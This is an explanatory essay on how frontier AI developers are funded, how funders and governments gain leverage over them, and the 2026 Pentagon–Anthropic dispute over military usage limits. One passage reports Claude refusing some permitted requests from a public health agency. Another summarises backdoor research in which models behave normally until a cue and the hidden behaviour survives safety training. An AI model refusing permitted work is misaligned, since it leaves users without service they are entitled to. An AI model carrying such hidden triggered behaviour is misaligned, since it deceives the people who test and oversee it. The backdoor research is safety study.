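# Private and government funding of frontier AI developers, and what each does to safety and accountability

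## Who pays for frontier AI, and what counts as independence from government?

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of the funding for these developers is private, which is unusual for a technology with such obvious military uses. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, compares AI with nuclear energy. The US government led nuclear development first, through the Manhattan Project, and private companies entered a decade later with power plants. In AI, companies have led from early on, while people are still discovering what the technology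 can do and what risks it brings.

Funding matters because a funder may gain a say in how a developer builds, releases and uses its models. Private funding covers at least half a dozen arrangements that give the funder quite different things, and people who disagree about whether it protects a developer's independence tend to overlook those differences. Some think it does, because a developer with investors and customers can refuse demands from its government that a publicly funded developer could not. Others reply that investors and customers make demands of their own, and that voters have no control over them.

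### Why compute costs so much

Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models, is a frontier developer's largest cost. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training text well. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or short chunk of text. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion operations, or 3.8 × 10²⁵, on up to 16,000 specialised chips. Developers tend to enlarge the model and the text together, and doubling both quadruples the arithmetic. According to Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024), Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on training its first transformer, the design behind today's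 language models, and almost $200 million on Gemini Ultra in 2023. Running a model is a further cost because every answer takes chip time.

Data centres also take years to plan and build, so a developer has to promise payment long before it knows what it will sell. Anthropic's stock-market filings show this unusually clearly. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculated from the October filing that the company spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A year later, it spent 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue. Anthropic owns very little of the equipment it uses. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had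 not yet begun. Other companies rely on those promises to borrow money and build the data centres.

### What each funder gets in return

Donors get the least in return for their money. They receive no share of the profits and no repayment, only the charity's legal duty to keep to its stated purpose and, occasionally, a seat on the board. OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, but it received under $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI's own later account, *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). In 2017 the founders worked out how much compute their research would take and concluded that they needed billions of dollars a year, which none of them thought a non-profit could raise. Musk agreed about the sum but disagreed with the others about who should control a for-profit version, and he left in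 2018.

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its non-profit. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares.

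Some of the founders stood to gain from deciding that donations would not be enough, because a company, unlike a charity, can give its staff shares. The conclusion still looks right. Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the company's final prospectus. That is about 12 percent of all American charitable giving in 2024, which Giving USA, the standard annual estimate, put at about $592 billion. Donations can pay for safety research or for a small laboratory some way behind the frontier, but probably not for frontier development.

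Shareholders get a share of future profits, which they can sell, and usually a vote. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed on the Nasdaq exchange at $83 a share. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering before fees, and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. It expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a Class N stock, mainly for business partners, which has the same economic rights as the public's shares but almost no votes. Amazon, with 14.6 percent of the company after the sale, and Google, with 13.4 percent, both hold Class N stock. Those percentages leave out the underwriters' extra shares, which lower both slightly. The founders and a separate trust choose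 the board.

A lender is owed interest and repayment whether or not the developer makes a profit, and it is repaid before shareholders if the company fails, but it gets no share of a success. Under Anthropic's largest financing document, the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are formal IOUs, in place of rent for equipment. Anthropic never receives this money in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9 percent annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a note left unpaid for five years would grow by about 56 percent.

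Broadcom is Anthropic's landlord and prospective lender, and since November it has also owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. This is supplier financing, in which a chip or cloud company invests in or lends to a developer that is also its customer. The supplier gets an ordinary investor's return plus a large, committed buyer for its product. Google put about $20 billion into Anthropic's shares during 2026. Zinner found that Anthropic has promised to spend, whether or not it uses the capacity, at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033, at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033. Further supplier money often depends on conditions such as revenue targets. Gertz and Kilcrease call these deals circular financing and worry that they concentrate the market. The deals can also inflate a chip company's sales, because the money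 it invests may return to it as purchases. In Anthropic's case, though, the promised spending is several times larger than the suppliers' investments, so most of it will have to come from other sources.

The money will mostly have to come from customers. They get a service but no vote or share of the profits, yet they may be the funders a developer watches most closely, because they can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that the compute bills are fixed while customers can leave whenever they like. So far, Anthropic has been gaining customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion. Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers,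 with more interest in safety and security, and consumers to know less about what they are buying.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams need none of this, because a parent company pays for them out of the profits of an older business, chiefly advertising. This protects them very well from lenders and anxious investors, but the parent gets the models and the staff's work, and has little to stop it from redirecting or closing the project. Outside investors have to buy shares in the whole parent, and at Meta even all of them together cannot outvote the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes.

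Governments have more ways to fund AI developers than anyone else. A grant pays for research the government wants, and in the United States the government normally also gets a free licence to use the resulting inventions. When a government buys AI services, it becomes a customer that can also make laws. A government loan earns interest and can carry conditions. With a loan guarantee, or backstop, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. This lets the developer borrow at a lower interest rate, and the government may collect a fee, but taxpayers bear the loss if the developer defaults. Because a guarantee requires little money upfront, it is politically easier than a grant of the same size.

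A state can also take shares, which give it a claim on profits and perhaps votes. The proposals for a US government stake in AI developers are of this kind. State-owned investment funds, known as sovereign wealth funds, already buy shares much as private investors do. Singapore's GIC was one of two lead investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026, and Gulf state funds hold stakes in several developers. So a "private" funding round can include a fair amount of money from foreign states. Lastly, a state can let developers use public computers. When Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a publicly funded European supercomputer in Italy. In return, a government mainly gets a domestic industry, plus whatever it required as a condition of the computer time.

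### The developers' finances in December 2026

Anthropic has now published most of its terms. OpenAI has not, because it is still a private company. In June it announced that it had confidentially submitted draft listing documents, but said a listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, investors were offering money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought itself worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By 1 December, it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, close to what investors had offered, and expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First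 Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*. It had received about $11 billion of the round by 6 November, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*.

The year's other large listing was SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI. It raised $75 billion in June, a record that Anthropic broke five months later, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

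| Developer | Who pays | Latest figures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Investors, suppliers, customers | $122 billion raised in March 2026 and about $11 billion in November; revenue of about $50 billion a year at the third-quarter rate; more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments (July 2026); listing expected in the first half of 2027 | Deutscher; EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, suppliers, customers | About $117 billion kept from the November 2026 share sale; Amazon 14.6 percent, Google 13.4 percent; roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments | Zinner |
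| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Alphabet | No separate accounts; Alphabet's capital spending for all purposes was about $91 billion in 2025 | Alphabet's annual results |
| Meta | Its own advertising profits | Capital spending for all purposes of about $72 billion in 2025 | Meta's annual results |
| xAI | Its parent, SpaceX | $75 billion raised at SpaceX's listing in June 2026, for the whole company | CBS News |
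| Mistral | Investors, customers, some French public money | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, most of it from ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines | Mistral's announcement |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder | No published accounts; $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model (December 2024), without research or earlier experiments | DeepSeek's technical report |

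The rows are not directly comparable. A parent company's capital spending covers search engines or rockets as well as AI, and the DeepSeek figure leaves out most of the cost of running a laboratory. The rows also overlap. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX under agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, so Anthropic's customers help fund a company whose own AI business competes with Claude. Still, no government appears as the main funder of any developer whose finances are public.

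### Who could pay if costs keep rising

That may not last. In a RAND paper, *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025) sort possible futures by who pays for training as models use ever more chips and electricity. One view is that governments would have to coordinate national and even global resources to support investment on the necessary scale, while the other is that the private sector may well manage it. The accounts of late 2026 give some idea of how much each can afford.

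Private money is enough for now. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing. With the $117 billion from the share sale, the company could meet the contractual payments due in the following year more than three times over without any revenue. Meeting the remaining $830 billion or so of its commitments will be harder, because that money has to come from future revenue or new funding, and revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $67 billion a year before salaries and other expenses. OpenAI's position looks tighter, because its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the present rate and investors have just offered it less than it asked for. That disappointing round suggests there is a limit to the price investors will pay, but it is weak evidence that private capital is running out, particularly since it came in the same month as the largest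 share sale on record.

Investors and customers together can therefore fund frontier AI for as long as revenue keeps multiplying. Alphabet and Meta can fund it for longer because their older businesses already earn the money. If revenue grows more slowly than costs, someone will have to cover the difference. The most likely sources are existing funders, namely suppliers that want to keep a customer in business and sovereign wealth funds that can wait decades for a return. A government guarantee would be easy to add, since private lenders would still provide the cash, and it becomes more tempting as the sums grow. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a single dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, and that this would weaken the government's bargaining position with it.

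Full government funding is much less plausible. The United States was spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research and development in 2024, according to SCSP (2024), a Washington policy group, against the $32 billion that a national commission had recommended. Anthropic's contractual bills for the coming year are more than twenty times what the government was spending and more than double what the commission recommended. The country could afford full funding, in the sense that Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments, which run over many years, is close to one year of US defence spending. But Congress would have to treat AI as something like a war effort, and the chips and data centres would still come from the same private suppliers.

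Costs may also fall. If DeepSeek's cheap training runs are part of a lasting trend, a university with publicly funded computers or a well-endowed charity could stay a year or two behind the leaders at modest cost. That would widen the choice of funders for everyone except the leaders, who would presumably spend their savings on larger models.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who call a developer independent of government may mean that it does not need the government's money, that the government does not control it, or that it does not need the government's permission. A developer is financially independent of a funder if it can keep operating when that funder withdraws. Control depends on who appoints the directors and who can overrule them. Permission covers the licences, approvals and clearances a company needs before it can build, sell or raise capital, and every large company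 needs some of them.

A developer can have one of these freedoms and lack another. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, owns shares in Mistral but does not run it, so public money does not always bring control. A small company that sold only to an army would have its own board and shareholders, but it would go out of business if the army stopped buying.

Anthropic is financially independent of the US government. Its best-known federal contract, which the Pentagon announced in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million, a little over 1 percent of what the company took in during the first half of 2026. No government official is entitled to a seat on its board. But Anthropic needed a government agency's consent to raise the private money that keeps it independent. It could not sell any shares until the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, declared its registration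 statement effective, which the agency did on 18 November, the day before trading began.

That consent was routine. The commission checks what a company discloses to investors and gives no opinion on whether its shares are worth buying, let alone on its AI policy. Officials have more discretion over other permissions. Data centres need planning approval and grid connections, and exporting advanced chips to many countries requires a licence. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend writing basic safety and security conditions into approvals for AI infrastructure, which would let a government shape a developer's conduct without funding it. Officials can also misuse this discretion. In 2026 the Pentagon imposed a supply-chain-risk designation on Anthropic, a finding that a supplier's product threatens national security, which can bar it from federal systems and contractors' work. A federal court in California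 ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic had the money to keep operating and go to court, but private funding gave it no way to prevent the designation.

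## How does funding turn into influence over a developer's decisions?

A funder's influence depends on its leverage, the power to change a developer's decision by threatening a loss or offering a gain. The amount a funder provides is a poor guide to its leverage. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court because it did not need the Pentagon's money. A developer with different funders might have given in at once, and Anthropic itself might give in to someone with more leverage over it.

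### What gives a funder power

The standard account comes from *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), in which the management scholars Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik founded resource dependence theory. They argued that an organisation's actions can be understood by looking at who controls the resources it needs. A funder has more power when its resource matters more to the organisation, when it can withhold that resource more freely, and when there are fewer substitutes.

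A resource's importance depends on more than its cost. An office spends little on electricity but has to close without it. Anthropic could lose a billion dollars of investment with little effect, but losing a billion dollars' worth of chips in the middle of a training run could delay a model.

A funder's freedom to withhold support depends largely on the contract. Anthropic's agreements to rent computing capacity from SpaceX, the parent of a competitor, run into 2029. But Zinner found in the listing documents that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. By then the capacity should cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, and SpaceX will be able to withdraw a large part of Anthropic's compute by cancelling.

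A frontier developer can replace an investor more easily than a chip supplier. Money is equally useful whoever provides it, and a listed company can sell shares to almost anyone, but very few companies sell the best AI chips in the quantities a frontier developer needs.

A funder needs all three advantages to have much power. For example, a bank that provides half of a company's funding has little influence over it if ten other banks would lend on the same terms.

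Dependence can also be mutual. In a 2005 revision of resource dependence theory, Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski separated two ideas that Pfeffer and Salancik had combined: how unequal the dependence is, and how much the two sides need each other overall. If a break would badly hurt both the funder and the developer, the developer has reason to doubt the funder's threat to leave, even if the developer would suffer more.

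### How a funder uses its power

The most visible way funders influence a developer is through contracts that release money only after the developer meets agreed conditions. Amazon, for instance, has offered Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which becomes available when Anthropic reaches a milestone for computing capacity.

Funding conditions work best for things both sides can foresee and measure. A chip company can easily tie a payment to how many of its chips are running, but tying it to whether a developer tests its models carefully enough would be much harder, because the two sides would argue about what "enough" means. Commercial contracts therefore tend to cover deliveries, deadlines and revenue. A government can write a measurable safety condition, such as a list of tests a developer must run before the government buys its model. It can just as easily demand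 that the developer drop a restriction on how the government uses the model.

A funder can influence decisions that the contract doesn't cover by threatening not to renew it. As the contract nears its end, the funder tells the developer, or lets it suspect, that renewal depends on some concession, and the developer has to decide whether the next contract is worth the concession. Developers face this choice more often when contracts are short, so a single five-year grant leaves its recipient freer than five one-year grants of the same total value.

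Shareholders have more direct influence because they elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. An investor with most of the votes can replace directors who disagree with it. An investor with one seat out of seven cannot decide anything alone, but it hears about decisions before the board makes them and can argue against them. Investors in private companies also often negotiate vetoes, for example over a sale of the company.

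Anthropic's largest suppliers hold shares without ordinary votes, so they mostly can't influence the company by voting. Their agreements also limit Google's stake to 14.99 percent and Amazon's to 12 percent. But each investor can waive its own limit, and Amazon held 14.6 percent after the listing.

Finally, a developer may do what a funder wants without being asked. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. People adjust their behaviour to what a powerful party would probably do if they displeased it. A manager at a developer might drop a proposal because a large customer would hate it, and might think of this as common sense. The customer never makes a demand, and may never learn that it had any influence.

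This kind of influence is hard to study because there is no threat to find. One approach is to compare organisations that depend on the same funder to different degrees. In a 1979 study, Salancik asked large American defence contractors about their efforts to hire and promote women. Firms that depended more on government sales tended to respond more fully. All had similar legal duties as federal contractors, so the difference probably reflected how much each had to lose. However, firms that rely on government contracts may also be better at answering letters that look official.

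Anthropic's listing documents may contain a more recent example of a developer anticipating what investors want, though the evidence is weak at best. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions in them of existential risk, the possibility that AI could end or permanently cripple human civilisation. He thought Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and was understating both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors would not have had to request this, but securities lawyers also prefer dull prose, which could explain the wording. A week later, Anthropic added a more alarming warning. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors it might "imminently" meet its own safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A company that cared only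 about reassuring investors would have left that out if the law allowed.

### When a developer gives way

A simple rule helps in comparing threats. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on AI developers. Suppose that a developer gives way when

q × L > V

where q is the chance, as the developer sees it, that the funder will carry out its threat, L is the total loss if that happens, and V is the value the developer puts on its own rule. L and V are both in dollars per quarter here. V is the most that the developer would sacrifice each quarter to keep the rule, for instance a ban on using its models for some military purpose.

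Anthropic described its $200 million Pentagon contract as a two-year agreement, which works out to $25 million a quarter if the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly. That would have been 1.8 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, which was $1.382 billion. A year later, quarterly revenue was $16.956 billion, and the share was about 0.15 percent. Anthropic's dependence on the contract fell by more than 90 percent because its revenue grew, with no change in the contract.

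If only the contract is at stake, L is $25 million. Even if Anthropic were certain to lose the contract, giving in would make sense only if the company valued keeping its own rule at less than $25 million a quarter.

The developer has much more to lose if carrying out the threat would also scare away other customers. If those customers account for 10 percent of revenue, L rises by $1.7 billion a quarter, or 68 times the value of the contract. At a 50 percent chance, the expected loss rises from $12.5 million a quarter to about $860 million.

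By comparison, a hypothetical developer earns 40 percent of its revenue from one ministry. The table is based on the assumption that every developer values its rule at 5 percent of its revenue, which would be about $850 million a quarter for Anthropic.

| What the developer would lose | L as a share of revenue | Chance of the threat at which it gives way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon contract alone, third quarter of 2025 | 1.8% | Never, even if the loss is certain |
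| The Pentagon contract alone, third quarter of 2026 | 0.15% | Never, even if the loss is certain |
| The contract and customers worth 10% of revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 10.15% | Above 49% |
| All sales to a ministry that provides 40% of revenue (hypothetical) | 40% | Above 12.5% |

The developer gives in to the ministry's threat even though it sees only a one-in-seven chance that the ministry will carry it out. The ministry needs no special powers to do so, since it can let the contract lapse. A government that buys very little from a developer has to apply pressure through the developer's other customers, as the Pentagon did with its supply-chain-risk designation.

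Lost revenue only roughly measures a developer's loss, because a developer with fewer customers needs less compute and some of its costs fall too. But Anthropic would save little at first because it has already promised to pay for so much capacity. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. If it had earned $1.7 billion less revenue with the same costs, that loss would have been about four times as large.

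The rule also treats every dollar alike, although a company close to bankruptcy would give in much sooner than a rich one. A developer may value its own rule more highly if one concession would invite further demands. A refusal can also attract customers or staff who admire it, which offsets some of the loss. Anthropic warned that the Pentagon's label could cost it billions, yet the Miami Herald reported that the number of businesses spending over $1 million a year with the company more than doubled in the months after February 2026, to more than 1,000. The label may still have hurt Anthropic, because demand for AI was growing so quickly that the company could have lost a lot of business and still grown.

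The main difficulty is V, how much a developer values keeping its own rule, because outsiders cannot observe it. A developer that refuses a demand may care deeply about its rule, or it may just think the funder is bluffing. The decision rule is therefore better for comparing two developers under the same threat than for predicting what either will do.

### What private funders could withhold

The same reasoning applies to investors and suppliers. Anthropic had committed to pay $70.7 billion over the coming year, more than four times its revenue in the latest quarter. In October its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). At that pace, a year's revenue would have covered the commitments and left about $10 billion for salaries and everything else. So Anthropic needed outside capital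 to grow as it planned, but it had raised enough for the coming year even before the listing. No single investor could have stopped it from meeting those commitments.

Anthropic's bills rise after the first year, to an average of roughly $117 billion a year, based on an EconoTimes report that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. If revenue stops growing, investors could ask for more in return for covering the gap between revenue and these bills.

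If an investor refuses to buy a developer's new shares, the developer can offer them to someone else. If Google declined to buy $10 billion of new Anthropic shares and the next buyer paid 5 percent less, Anthropic would have a one-time loss of $500 million. Losing a chip supplier could be much worse, because a developer needs chips to serve its customers. Google both buys shares and sells computing capacity, and its leverage probably comes more from the capacity.

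In March 2026 Google bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more whenever Anthropic asked for it before the end of 2030. To get the additional money, Anthropic had to satisfy conditions in certain agreements with other compute suppliers and reach targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic missed a revenue target, Google could postpone the money tied to that target. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past.

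AMD, a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia, promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. The arrangement rewards Anthropic for using AMD's hardware, but it gives AMD no obvious reason to care how Anthropic tests its models.

The listing weakened both sets of conditions. Google's $10 billion purchase alongside the public offering counted towards its promised $20 billion, and AMD's $2.5 billion purchase counted towards its $5 billion. As Zinner explained, this turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Neither company can now withhold that money, though up to $10 billion from Google and $2.5 billion from AMD remain conditional.

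Broadcom's terms are harsher. Rijo found in the contracts that the notes Broadcom accepts in place of rent usually carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, describes a greater danger, which is that certain defaults could make much of Anthropic's remaining rent due immediately while also limiting its ability to pay with notes. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's role as both supplier and lender creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute.

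Broadcom would also have a lot to lose from a break. KSL reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a deal in which a new company will borrow money, buy chips that use Broadcom's technology and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is giving the new company "residual value support" equal to the safest layer of the debt, which roughly means that Broadcom will help cover a shortfall if the chips turn out to be worth too little.

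Epoch AI, a research group, describes similar support for about $35 billion of debt, much of which Broadcom would back if Anthropic stopped paying. Google has promised support if Fluidstack, which provides data centres for Anthropic, stops paying its rent. These promises lower q in the earlier rule, because carrying out a threat would also cost the supplier money. They also give both suppliers a strong interest in Anthropic's revenue.

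The existence of these rights does not show that anyone has used them, as Zinner says of the suppliers' contracts. There is no public evidence that Google, AMD or Broadcom has pressed Anthropic to change a safety decision. The conditions that Zinner and Rijo describe concern revenue, chips and payment, but a revenue target could still discourage a developer from delaying a model for further testing. A delay that reduced Anthropic's revenue by 10 percent in one quarter would lower its twelve-month total by about 5 percent. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would then miss a target, because it blacked out the targets in the published contracts.

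Anthropic's computing bills may put more pressure on it than any of these rights. By November, its minimum commitment to Google had risen to about $121.3 billion. Anthropic can end that agreement, or its similar one with Amazon, only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. If Anthropic held back a model for six months, it would still have to pay for the computers meant to run that model. This gives it a reason to release sooner even if neither company asks it to.

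Shorter contracts would relieve some of this pressure, but they are expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations were the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

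## Can a government press a developer that it does not fund?

Anthropic could easily do without the Pentagon's money. Yet within ten days of a meeting in February 2026, the government had told every federal agency to stop using Claude, told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, and excluded the company from defence work under two laws. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

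### How the dispute developed

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

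Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used its special version of Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits.

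In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do what it now can with data about Americans. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" wording. The private emails between the two sides stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

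By then both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published an essay and gave an interview to the New York Times, and newspapers quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as an essential supplier, and Lin later counted this inconsistency against the government.

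Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

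Hegseth's ban could have done Anthropic far more damage than losing the contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, and Anthropic rents computing capacity from all three. His words, read literally, would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The ban therefore greatly raised the possible loss in the earlier rule for when a developer gives way, although the government had no more of its own money to withdraw. It also threatened Anthropic's private funding, since Amazon and Google are large shareholders in the company.

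Agencies began complying that evening. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and within days the Treasury and the State Department were removing it. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

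### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon had a serious argument as well as insults. A commander needs to know before a battle whether a tool will work during it, and contract terms such as "autonomous warfare" are imprecise. A missile-defence system that fires faster than a person can react is arguably autonomous, and few people would want officers to stop and ask the supplier's lawyers whether the contract allows it. If the supplier decides what such terms mean, a company executive gains influence over lawful operations for which officers are responsible.

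Michael said in a sworn statement that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any approval role beyond its usage policy. But having to call for an exception during an attack is still a poor arrangement.

There had also been actual friction. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation in a conversation with a Pentagon software contractor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.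 An official planning the next operation could still reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object.

The Pentagon's last argument was that a supplier that objected to a war might hide unwanted behaviour in a model update, and that inspecting the model's parameters would not reveal it. Anthropic's own research makes this more plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Ordinary testing before deployment could miss similar behaviour.

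*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical" supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else and to keep Claude out of contractors' work on military systems. They do not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not use it for payroll. The worry about hidden behaviour also applies to every supplier of AI models. In court the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, but said that it did not trust the company.

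### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, dates from 2010 and covers the military's national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and is available to agencies generally. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

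Anthropic had to bring two cases, both filed on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under the 2018 law. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

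The final rulings came a month apart.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions under review | The President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Kind of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
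| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the penalty | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion were enough |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

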